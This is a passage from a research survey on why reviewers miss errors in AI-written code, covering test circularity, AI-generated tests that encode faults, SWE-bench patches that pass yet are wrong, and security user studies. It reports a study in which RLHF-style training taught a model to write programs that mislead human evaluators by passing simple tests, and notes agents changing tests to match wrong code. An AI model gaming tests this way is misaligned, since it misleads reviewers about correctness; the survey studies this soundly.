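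Of the wrong answers, 54% reflected a misunderstanding of the question, 36% contained a factual error, such as a false claim about what an API does, and 28% contained faulty code. An answer could have more than one kind of error. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, while 39% were incorrect uses of an API, library or function. Even in 2023, then, the code was nearly always well formed. Current models are far more accurate, so the overall error rate is now only of historical interest.

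The researchers then gave 12 programmers, 11 of them students, 20 minutes to assess pairs of answers to programming questions, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. ChatGPT's answers were wrong for five of the eight questions. Participants could read documentation and run the code, and all of them ran some of it, but they still overlooked the errors in wrong answers 39% of the time. Kabir and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate (how often participants judged correct answers to be wrong) alongside this figure, so we can't tell how much of it reflects a general tendency to accept answers.

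Seven of the 12 people interviewed said that logical-sounding explanations and thorough, readable solutions led them to believe a wrong answer. Six mentioned a lack of expertise, although familiarity with the topic was not significantly related to missed errors. These accounts may be unreliable. The interviewees gave them after the researchers had revealed which answers were wrong, and people often don't know what influenced them, as the programmers in the eye-tracking experiments showed. It is also easier to say that an answer was well explained than to admit not checking it.

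Kabir and colleagues gave both answers in each pair the same font and layout, but ChatGPT's wording was more formal than people's. ChatGPT was also wrong more often, so to isolate the effect of style, the researchers would have needed the same wrong answer in a polished and a plain version. When participants could compare the two sources, they rated the less polished human answers higher for correctness, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21 for ChatGPT's.

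Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer about 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so the figure would have been about 63% if participants had chosen without regard to correctness. Participants preferred a ChatGPT answer only about 20 times, so the difference could be due to chance.

Kabir and colleagues also observed that participants often missed errors when they had to run the code in an editor or read long documentation to check it. This supports the rival explanation. As with the emissions rules in Beck and colleagues' experiment, having the reference available did not always lead participants to catch the errors. In Kabir and colleagues' study, this may have been because they were short of time.

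### Students repairing deliberate bugs

Noticing an error is only one of the difficulties. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) shows how people do when they don't have to notice the error themselves. It analyses 2,636 sessions from 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. Students described a program in words, GPT-4o mini wrote it in C, and hidden tests ran on the result. If the code failed, the student received it unchanged. If it passed, the system normally replaced it with a version that had a small bug.

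The planted bugs left the code tidy and close to correct. One made a counter go up by two instead of one, and another started a loop one position too late. Some were wrong values, such as an initial carry of 1 instead of 0 in a program for adding binary numbers. All the examples Pădurean and colleagues give are logical errors, because a student could work out the right value from the task. The researchers did not vary how the code looked.

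When the first faulty code in a session contained a planted bug, 92% of the students who chose to edit it got it working without asking the model again, compared with 63% when the code had failed without a planted bug. Fixing a planted bug typically took four single-character changes, compared with 24 for the model's own failures. These results don't show that planted bugs are easier to fix in general, because the planted bugs were always in code that had just passed every test, whereas the model's own failures often came from a misunderstood task.

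These figures don't measure how often students detect errors, because the instructions warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes and failed tests showed them when it had. The study shows that even beginners can usually repair a nearly correct program once they know it is wrong. For errors of this kind, at least, the harder part of reviewing plausible code may be noticing the error. In the dinar example, the circular test passes, so the reviewer has no failed test to reveal the mistake.

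### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the polish of AI-generated code and counted the factual errors reviewers missed, which would be the most direct test of whether polish hides those errors. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose that polished, idiomatic code makes reviewers check less deeply and therefore less effectively. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test, part of a theory of code review they built from a sample of blog posts, articles and Reddit discussions, which they analysed with the help of a language model.

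Several experiments include part of the design needed to test whether well-formed code hides errors. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) varied one surface cue, the presence of comments. After solving a problem in JavaScript, 173 programmers saw a GPT-4 solution with or without comments and could revise their own code. The researchers measured adoption by how closely the final code resembled GPT-4's. Comments affected how much of the solution people adopted, regardless of their expertise. But all the solutions were correct, so adopting them was not a mistake, and the comments may have helped people understand the code as well as making it look better.

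In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 32 beginners correct and faulty Python functions written by a language model, some with comments and some without, and asked them to predict what each function would return. The beginners succeeded in only 32.5% of tasks. The faults were logical rather than factual, and the study measured understanding. A student who mispredicts a faulty function's output wouldn't necessarily approve the code. Beginners who struggle with the language itself are also a poor guide to professional reviewers.

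*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Singh and colleagues that resembled code review more closely. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision to a piece of code. The researchers varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed it to a person or an AI system. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

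People accepted more wrong code when it was harder to follow, most likely because complexity made the errors harder to find, as bad formatting seems to have done in Albayrak and Davenport's experiment. This suggests that ease of reading isn't the main reason people accept wrong code, although the result doesn't test the effect of polish directly, since complex code can also be tidy.

None of these experiments isolated errors that depend on outside knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) did, but its reviewers were AI models. It describes five functions, each with code that is wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One divided an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days where the convention is to use the actual number of days, and another applied a flat tax rate instead of separate rates for each income bracket. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure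 the convention was and which family of models reviewed the code.

The functions' presentation did not vary in that test either, so polish can't explain the range. Human reviewers would probably show a similarly wide range, so a single detection rate for "wrong facts" would mean little without a record of which facts the reviewers already knew.

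## What passing tests do to a reviewer's judgement

A reviewer who doesn't know a convention about insurance premiums can still see the green mark showing that the code passed its tests. If reviewers take the mark as a sign that the facts in the code are right, passing tests could hide errors that tidy formatting alone would not. Whether they should trust the mark depends on where the tests' expected answers come from and which cases the tests cover.

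### What a passing test proves

A passing test shows only that the code produced the expected answer for the chosen input in that run. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a change that passes its tests "plausible", which is weaker than "correct". A pass is good evidence that a change is correct only if the tests cover the behaviour that matters, their expected answers are right and the software that runs them works.

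The recorded test results can also be wrong. In one early experiment on automatic repair, the patched PHP interpreter (the program that runs PHP code) was itself used to help determine whether its tests passed. More recently, researchers corrected the software that reads the test logs for a popular benchmark, which changed the recorded results of 79 patches.

How much a pass should reassure a reviewer also depends on how often wrong code passes, which the reviewer can't tell from the pass itself. Suppose that 40 of 100 changes are wrong and that correct changes always pass. If a fifth of the wrong ones pass too, 8 of the 68 passing changes are wrong, or 12%. If nine tenths of them pass, 36 of 96 are wrong, or 38%. If every wrong change comes with a circular test, all 100 changes pass and 40% of them are wrong, the same share as before testing.

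### Three ways a wrong fact gets past the tests

Errors of fact are especially likely to survive testing because the test can repeat them, as in the dinar example. Someone who tests a sorting function will usually work out the expected order by hand, so a slip in the code is unlikely to recur in the test. But someone who believes that every currency has two decimal places will apply that belief in both the code and the test.

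A test can also replace the real service with a stand-in, which programmers call a mock. Mocks make tests fast and avoid charging real cards. Suppose a program checks each order against a table of minimum charges before it contacts the payment service, and the table gives 100 forints where Stripe's documentation gives 175:

```python
MINIMUM_CHARGE = {"USD": Decimal("0.50"), "HUF": Decimal("100")}

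def test_small_order_in_forints() -> None:
    service = Mock()
    service.charge.return_value = "accepted"
    assert checkout(service, Decimal("120"), "HUF") == "accepted"
```

The mock returns "accepted" for any amount, because the test's author told it to. The real service would refuse 120 forints.

The third possibility is that no test runs the case. If the only test places an order in dollars, it may run every line of `checkout` without looking up the forint. Coverage, a common measure of the share of lines that tests run, would then be 100%. Wu and colleagues add that a test can run a line without checking what it computed.

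A reviewer who reads the tests can notice a mock or a missing currency. A circular test gives no such clue, so the reviewer has to compare its expected answer with a source outside the code.

### How often AI-written tests repeat a fault

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often a model writes tests that treat an error as correct behaviour. They took 145 merged pull requests from three scientific Python projects and made small changes to the code, such as replacing a constant or reversing a comparison. They kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but that some other test could detect. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code and the faulty new code, but not the correct version. The model wrote a test for the changed lines and revised it up to six times to make it pass.

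The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code:

| Result of the AI-written test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests in the first row treat the fault as the intended behaviour. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing component, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The model wrote a test that passed only if the call raised that error.

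Tests in the second row reveal the fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept them for the analysis, but a normal test generator would discard them because it keeps only tests that pass on the code it is given. In ordinary use, a reviewer would see only tests that treat the fault as correct and tests that can't detect it.

When the researchers followed the protective tests through later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% still passed only on the faulty code at the end. The projects' own tests would later have caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit. A developer who corrects such a fault will see the protective test fail and may reasonably suspect the correction.

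These faults were artificial, and the researchers chose pull requests whose changes the existing tests didn't fully cover. The rate could be higher for a model's own factual errors. A model writing tests may detect a reversed check, but it will miss a wrong constant that matches its own mistake. Similarly, an earlier paper, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), examined tests for 24 Java projects and found that the models' expected answers mainly captured what the code did, which is a problem when the code is wrong.

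The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much ordinary test suites miss. The projects' own tests missed at least 17% of the faults that a test could detect in SciPy, 19% in Qiskit and 61% in pandas. These shares, calculated from the paper's counts, are probably higher than usual because of how the researchers chose the pull requests.

AI-written tests are also a weak filter for AI-written patches. Wu and colleagues report an experiment that ran hidden tests on patches that had already passed generated tests. The hidden tests caught failures in 50 of 229 patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22%) and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o (33%). When the models used the generated tests to revise their patches, more patches passed those tests, but the share of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose to 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 36% for GPT-4o, because the revisions had partly fitted the code to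 the generated tests.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter standard, using 619 tasks and more than 82,000 candidate patches. The best system wrote tests that failed before the known fix and passed after it on 59% of tasks. Its tests also accepted every correct candidate and rejected every wrong one on only 9% of tasks. A single error was enough to fail a task, so the 9% figure makes errors on individual patches look more common than they are. Still, the results show that a test can reproduce a reported bug and yet be unreliable for telling correct repairs from wrong ones.

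### Programs trained to pass two easy tests

The experiment that comes closest to measuring how passing tests affect human judgement, though now a historical one, is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They were concerned that a model might learn to seem right instead of being right. The paper covers both reading comprehension and programming, but only the programming half involves tests.

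The researchers first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to imitate solutions from APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. They then trained it further by rewarding programs that passed each problem's two simplest tests. A test counted as simple if many of the earlier model's programs passed it.

This reward stood in for human ratings, which were too scarce for training. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward also correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than actual correctness did (0.49).

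Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs the model had written before and after this training. They had up to ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and did not know which version of the model they were judging. Nobody saw the same problem twice. They earned more money for correct and confident verdicts.

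The further training made the programs more convincing but hardly more correct. The students' approval rate rose 14.3 percentage points, and their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that both versions got wrong, the students wrongly approved 47.9% of the programs, up from 29.6%.

The students did not appear to check the later programs less. They spent an average of 558 seconds on them, compared with 540 on the earlier ones, and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs. Both averages were close to the ten-minute limit, so the time spent could not have risen much, but it could have fallen a lot.

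The misleading programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so the students found the logic harder to follow and relied more on running tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the earlier one passed 58.3% of the full APPS tests but failed the first test a student tried. The later one passed only 26.8% of the full tests but passed every test the student wrote.

This is evidence that people trust passing tests too much. It does not support the idea that they check less or are swayed by tidy code, since the students worked at least as hard and the rougher programs misled them more often. The students had written the tests themselves, so the expected answers did not come from the model. Their tests missed errors because training had selected programs that handled simple cases well, whether or not the rest was right.

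When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing all the APPS tests, its programs became more correct and misled people far less. This suggests that the weak reward caused most of the harm, rather than further training in general.

The evidence is thin. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the later programs, but with so few people the difference in error rates only just reached significance (p = 0.049). The evaluators were students judging puzzle-like problems under a time limit, and the model is small and old. Despite the paper's title, the programming model's training used no human ratings. A model trained with a more thorough set of tests may not learn the same weakness.

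Reviewers could also find the errors by reasoning, because each problem description stated what the program had to do. The experiment therefore can't show how often people would approve a wrong fact. The experiment is relevant to coding agents because an agent that revises its code until the visible tests pass also selects for code that passes them, though it does so one change at a time and without retraining the model.

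### Reviewing tests and trusting the green mark

If reviewers trust tests too much, reading the tests first might help. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on this approach with 93 developers and more than 150 reviews. Developers who started with the tests found the same proportion of defects in the production code (the code that customers use) as the others. They found more defects in the tests but fewer maintainability problems in the production code.

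Reading the tests first seems to have shifted reviewers' attention to the tests from another part of the change. This should help them notice a mock or a missing case. It may not help much with circular tests, because the expected answer looks like any other number. A reviewer who reads a wrong expected answer first might even take it as the specification for the code that follows, though the experiment didn't examine this.

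Most developers in the accompanying interviews and survey preferred to review production code first because they considered it more important. Reviews on GitHub are consistent with that preference. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) examined reviews of pull requests that contained both test and production files, excluding those in which the reviewer followed alphabetical order. Reviewers reviewed all the tests first in 29% of them, and most of the others began with production code.

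Reviewers are also almost half as likely to discuss a test file as a production file when a change contains both, according to Bacchelli's (2022) summary of Spadini's *When Testing Meets Code Review* (2018). Yet the 2018 study detected no relationship between whether a file was a test and whether defects affected it, so reviewers had no obvious reason to treat tests as the safer part of a change.

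The nearest evidence on the green mark's effect is observational, rather than from an experiment that showed reviewers the same change with and without the mark. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) repeated Spadini's study on GitHub and compared reviews of tests before and after projects adopted GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated checks. According to FORRT's *When testing meets code review*, a record in a database of replications, comments about improving tests and about finding defects both became less common after adoption.

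Perhaps reviewers commented less because they relaxed once a machine was checking the code. But the checks may also have removed problems before reviewers could comment on them, and projects that adopt automated checks may change their review habits for other reasons at the same time. A fall in comments also does not show that reviewers missed more errors. In the experiment by Bertram and colleagues, reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when the code was labelled as machine-generated. This is more direct evidence that reviewers sometimes rely on tests instead of reading the code, but it does not show whether they missed more errors either.

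### Patches that passed and then failed

Researchers can also re-examine AI patches that have already passed their tests. Many have used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI system receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and its patch counts as correct if it passes tests written by the project's developers.

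In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 passing patches from three systems. The benchmark had run only the test files that the human developers changed when they fixed the problem. When the researchers ran all the developers' existing tests, 7.8% of the patches failed.

The researchers then had a model write tests to find differences between each AI patch and the human one. They found a difference in 29.6% of patches and inspected 77 of these by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51, often because the problem description didn't specify the right behaviour. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. If some of the undecided patches were wrong, the true share is higher.

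One of the wrong patches was for a mathematics library that reported an error about imaginary coordinates when there weren't any. The AI system's patch switched off the check whenever a certain setting was active. The false error disappeared and the benchmark's tests passed, but the library now accepted coordinates that really were imaginary. Wang, Pradel and Liu could not tell from the two patches alone that the AI system's patch was wrong. They had to look up how another function behaved under that setting, much as a reviewer has to look up an embedded fact.

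In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added tests for neglected code and for plausible wrong solutions. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from 30 leading systems, and the top score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. Stricter tests can also reject good code. Wu and colleagues note that in 53 of the 500 tasks, the first version of the new tests required details specific to the human solution, and Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove those tests.

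People also sometimes disagree about whether tests are adequate. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the newer benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, human engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of tasks was tests that checked too little. A process based on AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, gave a figure of 4.1%.

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects whether they would merge 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The patches came from models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and newer models have since overtaken them all.

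The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this rate as a baseline to adjust for disagreement between reviewers, and even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. They rejected patches mainly for poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, or failure to solve the problem. For some of the newer models, much of the remaining trouble was code quality, so AI-generated code that passes its tests isn't always well-formed by a maintainer's standards.

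METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests, in place of the usual checks. Knowing this evidently didn't stop them from objecting. But METR paid them for careful reviews, and no group reviewed the patches without this information, so their approval rate might have been lower without it. The study also can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody independently established how many of the approved patches were wrong.

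An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found a similar result with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the human developers' tests in 38% of attempts at 18 tasks. METR's staff then inspected 15 of its pull requests and judged none ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the tests, one still lacked correct core functionality, and all four included inadequate tests of their own. Four pull requests are far too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they show that an agent's code can pass good tests written by someone else while its own tests check too little.

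### When the test is the part that's wrong

Most records of software projects show only finished changes and omit the mistakes an agent made and corrected along the way. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, found some of these mistakes in the full transcripts of one project, a program that recovers the formats of messages exchanged by Apple software. Claude models wrote all 21,000 lines of the program and a test suite of about the same size, following 678 instructions from a human user.

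Leith searched the transcripts for a failing test run, followed by an edit and a later pass. An AI model sorted the causes, leaving out cases in which the agent had broken the code on purpose to try out a test, and a person checked every case that it classified as a defect. Of 105 occasions on which Claude wrote code, 15 (14.3%) contained a real error that a test run exposed before the change was committed, or saved to the project's history:

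| What was wrong | Occasions |
|---|---|
| A new test or its sample data | 8 |
| The program's own code | 4 |
| An old test that no longer matched a correct change | 3 |

In 11 of the 15 cases, the code was right and the test was wrong or out of date. These cases come from one project, with few errors and incomplete transcripts, so the proportions may be very different elsewhere. Still, they are a reason to review an agent's tests as critically as its code.

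The search could find only errors that made a test fail. If Claude had put the same wrong fact in both the code and the test, the test would have passed from the start, and the occasion would have counted among the 90 clean ones.

When a test fails, the agent must also choose whether to change the test or the code. In this project, changing the test was usually right. But if the test has the correct value for a constant and the code does not, changing the test to match the code removes a useful warning. The test then checks the code against the code's own error, and the reviewer sees only that it passes.

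## Security studies of people coding with AI assistants

Tests mostly check that a program works when people use it as intended, so code can pass all its tests and still have security faults that matter when somebody deliberately misuses the program. Many of these faults are wrong facts embedded in the code, such as an outdated encryption setting or a library version with a known flaw. Since 2022, several research groups have counted security faults in code that people wrote with and without an AI assistant.

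### Two wrong values that pass their tests

The first example is an encryption setting. AES, a widely used cipher, scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes. For longer messages the programmer must also choose a mode, which determines how the cipher treats one block after another. In a popular Python library, the choice comes down to one word:

```python
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_EAX)
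```

ECB mode encrypts each block of a message separately, so identical blocks produce identical encrypted blocks. If a file held each employee's salary in a separate block, a thief without the key could see which employees earn the same amount. EAX mode combines each block with a different value, which hides the repetition, and also produces a tag that reveals tampering. Both modes pass a typical test, which encrypts a message, decrypts it and checks that the original text comes back.

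The second example concerns passwords. A well-run website doesn't store them directly. It puts each one through a hash function, which turns it into a string that nobody can simply convert back, and compares the strings when somebody logs in. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, put this line into Java code that they asked people to review:

```java
private final static String HASH_ALGORITHM = "MD5";
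```

MD5 is very fast, so an attacker who steals the stored password hashes can try enormous numbers of likely passwords until one matches. Specialists recommend deliberately slow functions such as bcrypt. A test that registers a user, logs in with the right password and then tries a wrong one will still pass with MD5. It would also pass with `"SHA-256"`, a newer function that lacks some of MD5's weaknesses but is still too fast for passwords. A reviewer who knows only that MD5 is out of date might approve SHA-256.

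MD5 was once a normal choice, and public code still contains many examples of it. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason language models suggest it, much as they suggest outdated library calls.

### Less secure answers and more confidence

The best-known user study is by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*. They gave 47 people, mostly university students, up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. Of these, 33 could put questions to Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, in a separate window and copy its answers. The other 14 worked without it. Everyone could run their code and search the web. The researchers analysed five tasks and judged how secure each answer was:

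| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

The first two tasks depended heavily on embedded facts. To sign a message, a program needs a random number, and a predictable one can expose the secret key. Most of the faulty signatures in the AI group came from a library with an unsafe source of randomness, and the documentation of such libraries often warned about this. One participant received code that used the `ecdsa` library. They added a missing import, wrote some tests and submitted the answer after the tests passed. Another participant received encryption code that used the safe EAX mode but didn't return the tag,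 and concluded that the tag wasn't needed.

The folder task was different because a careful reader could find the usual mistake by reasoning. Codex often checked only whether a file's path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../secrets` passes this check, but the `..` leads out of the folder.

Perry and colleagues' evidence of harm is weaker than their summary suggests. They describe the AI group's code as significantly less secure, but the control group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for seven percentage points of the group's results. In their analysis of all five tasks together, which adjusts for experience, the odds of a secure answer were about 47% lower with AI (p = 0.056; 95% interval from 72% lower to 2% higher). No single task showed a significant difference in this analysis after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper is also inconsistent about how many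 people in the control group wrote database code open to SQL injection, an attack in which a database executes a user's input as a command. The figure is 7% in the text and 21% in the table.

On every task, the AI group was on average more confident than the control group that its answers were secure. The gap was wide among people whose encryption was insecure. Those with AI rated their confidence that it was secure at 3.5, and those without rated it at 2.0. Within the AI group, people with insecure answers also trusted the assistant more than people with secure answers did. For signing, the average trust ratings were 3.53 and 1.0, but the 1.0 comes from the only person in the AI group who signed the message securely.

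### Little difference in C

Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Half the students saw suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. The students had two weeks, could use the web and received a set of basic tests.

The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a rate of severe flaws per line up to 10% higher in the AI group. Among functions that compiled, the results were strong enough to rule out a larger increase (p = 0.04). Among those that also passed the basic tests, the results narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.06). The functions that passed still averaged 2.24 severe flaws per function with AI and 2.14 without.

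One example of how the tests missed these flaws is a function that had to write an item's description into a space of limited size. Codex suggested `sprintf`, which keeps writing however long the text is, and a student submitted the suggestion unchanged. The code passed the basic tests, but an item with a very long name would overwrite neighbouring memory. The 100-character limit was at the top of the same file, so a reviewer could have found the error without looking anything up.

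The assistant may still have affected which mistakes students made. One common error was storing a reference to an item's name instead of a copy, which fails if the program later frees that memory. Of the 24 AI-assisted students whose final code contained this error, 17 had first seen it in a suggestion. The 24 students accepted 53 of the 230 suggestions that contained it. They may have rejected many of the other 77% without noticing anything wrong, because the assistant made a new suggestion at almost every pause in typing.

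Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, had 25 people, nearly all students, solve two problems in C, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. They scored each solution from 0 to 100 by how many of the possible kinds of vulnerability it avoided. Solutions to the easier problem, a sign-in function, averaged 77.3 with Copilot and 80.9 without. Solutions to the harder one, processing a file of transactions, averaged 56.7 with Copilot and 50.0 without. The abstract emphasises the improvement on the harder problem, but neither difference was close to significant (p = 0.44 and 0.36).

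### Why the results differ

The three experiments differed in almost everything except their reliance on students:

| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues | Asare and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Languages** | Python, JavaScript, C | C | C |
| **Task** | Five short tasks, most with an obvious security risk | One program with 11 functions to write | Two longer problems |
| **Time** | Two hours in all | Two weeks | One hour per problem |
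| **AI system** | Larger Codex model, in a separate window | Smaller Codex model, in the editor | Copilot, in the editor |

The most important difference is probably the kind of task. The encryption and signing tasks required knowing particular libraries and settings, while most of the faults in the C programs were slips in handling memory or checking input. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm from AI in their one C task. Improta and colleagues found a similar split in code that models wrote with no person involved. The models' code had more security warnings than human code in Python and Java, and more severe ones, but fewer high-severity memory warnings in C.

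How people received the code may also have mattered. With a separate window, they could ask for a complete answer and paste it in. In the editor, the assistant mostly continued what they were already writing, and students in the shopping list experiment typed about 60% of the final code themselves. People in all three studies were allowed to edit the AI's code and search the web, so permission can't explain why the results disagree, but those with two weeks had far more time to do so than those with two hours. In the folder task, people who found the secure solution either already knew it or came across it on the web. Perry and colleagues suspect that those with an assistant searched less.

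The model's strength is a less convincing explanation, since the worse results came from the experiment with the larger Codex model. Chance may also account for part of the disagreement, because the experiments were small and a modest harmful effect would be compatible with all three.

### Professionals with a newer model

These early models are now outdated, but a more recent experiment also found no clear effect on security. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, recruited 44 professional Java developers through a freelancing site. Each completed one task with Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4o, and another without AI. The tasks were to open a secure connection to a server and to let a program read a user's Gmail inbox with the user's consent. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, and they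 could search the web.

None of the working or nearly working programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For the secure connection, developers had to choose a version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a program and a server. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 have known weaknesses, but a program that allows them still connects and exchanges data normally. Nineteen of the 22 programs written without Copilot and 18 of the 22 written with it specified an outdated protocol or no version.

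Some of these programs may have been safe in practice, because recent releases of Java switch the old versions off by default. To tell, a reviewer would have to know which release the program runs on. All 44 programs had the other main fault in this task, which was failing to check that the server's certificate belonged to the intended server.

Every program was insecure, so the overall result could not have been worse with Copilot and can't rule out harm from it. The counts of individual faults are more informative, and they hardly differed with and without Copilot. With Copilot, 20 of 22 Gmail programs worked, compared with 10 of 22 without it. A login that doesn't work seldom reaches customers, so Copilot could increase the number of insecure programs in use without making each program less secure.

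Few developers used Copilot to check for security problems. Seven mentioned security in their prompts, but five of them had copied the wording from the task. One of the other two asked for a security review, received several recommendations and left the code as it was. The researchers later asked Copilot to improve the code from the saved sessions according to "security best practices". It corrected 13 of 14 TLS version faults but only 42% of the missing certificate checks, and it overlooked several faults in the Gmail programs.

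Models newer than GPT-4o also produce such faults. Improta and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, chosen because earlier code for them had many problems, and an automatic scanner found security issues in about a third of the model's solutions. No developers took part, so the study did not measure how many of the faults a person would have caught.

### Confidence and the look of the code

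Overconfidence is common in these studies, but it is much less clear that AI causes it. In the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, developers agreed that they had solved the task securely in 31 of 44 cases with Copilot and 31 without it. They disagreed in three cases with Copilot and eight without, but this difference was not significant. In the study by Asare and colleagues, people working on the harder problem were more confident in their code's security with Copilot, but their code was also slightly more secure on average.

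The main evidence that an assistant raises confidence without improving the code therefore comes from Perry and colleagues. Their AI group produced correct code less often than the control group for both encryption (67% against 79%) and signing (55% against 64%), so having more working programs can't explain the AI group's greater confidence.

None of these experiments varied how the code looked. The AI group's confidence might have come from tidy code, trust in the assistant or help with an unfamiliar language, and the design can't separate these. One participant's remark about the assistant does point to a surface cue: "Yes I trust [the AI], it used library functions." Library calls make code look professional, but in the signing task the choice of library was the main source of the faults.

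People's knowledge also affected how readily they accepted the AI's code. In the encryption task, participants without security experience copied 22.4% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 9.2% for those with experience. Both groups used the same model, so the tidiness of its code is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap did not appear in the signing task, where the figures were 15.0% and 16.7%, perhaps because general security experience doesn't include knowing which signing library has a poor source of randomness.

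An assistant may also change people's habits too slowly for a two-hour session to show. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) raises this possibility based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, some of whom had used AI throughout their careers. A group this small can suggest how habits change, but it can't establish how much more people miss as a result.

### What reviewers miss without AI

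In all of these studies, the people who judged the code had also written it or asked for it. Two experiments on ordinary code review, neither involving AI, give a better idea of what a second person would catch.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them experienced developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The code failed to check its input in one of two ways. One version allowed SQL injection, and the other accepted a negative quantity, which worked to the user's advantage.

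Of the 80 reviewers given the first version, 52 (65%) found the flaw, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) given the second. SQL injection is a textbook attack, and many reviewers recognised it on sight. To find the other flaw, reviewers had to think of trying a negative number, just as readers of the faulty assertion for `common` had to think of a list with a repeated value. Polish and missing documentation do not explain the gap, because both flaws had the same cause, were in nearly identical code and could be found by reasoning.

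The researchers then told the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and 7 found the unchecked quantity, but 60 of the 146 still found nothing. Inattention therefore explained a large share of the failures to spot SQL injection, a well-known flaw, but a much smaller share for the more obscure unchecked quantity.

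The MD5 line from the later experiment is closer to the dinar error, because a reviewer has to know something that the code doesn't state. It appeared in a 160-line change, written by people, for registering users. The researchers told reviewers to assume that the code compiled and passed all tests. Many programmers know that MD5 is the wrong choice, but 26 of the 33 reviewers (79%) who weren't told to look for security problems missed it. Those who were told to look did much better. Because 79% of the first group already missed the error, a tidier presentation could have raised that group's miss rate by at most 21 percentage points.

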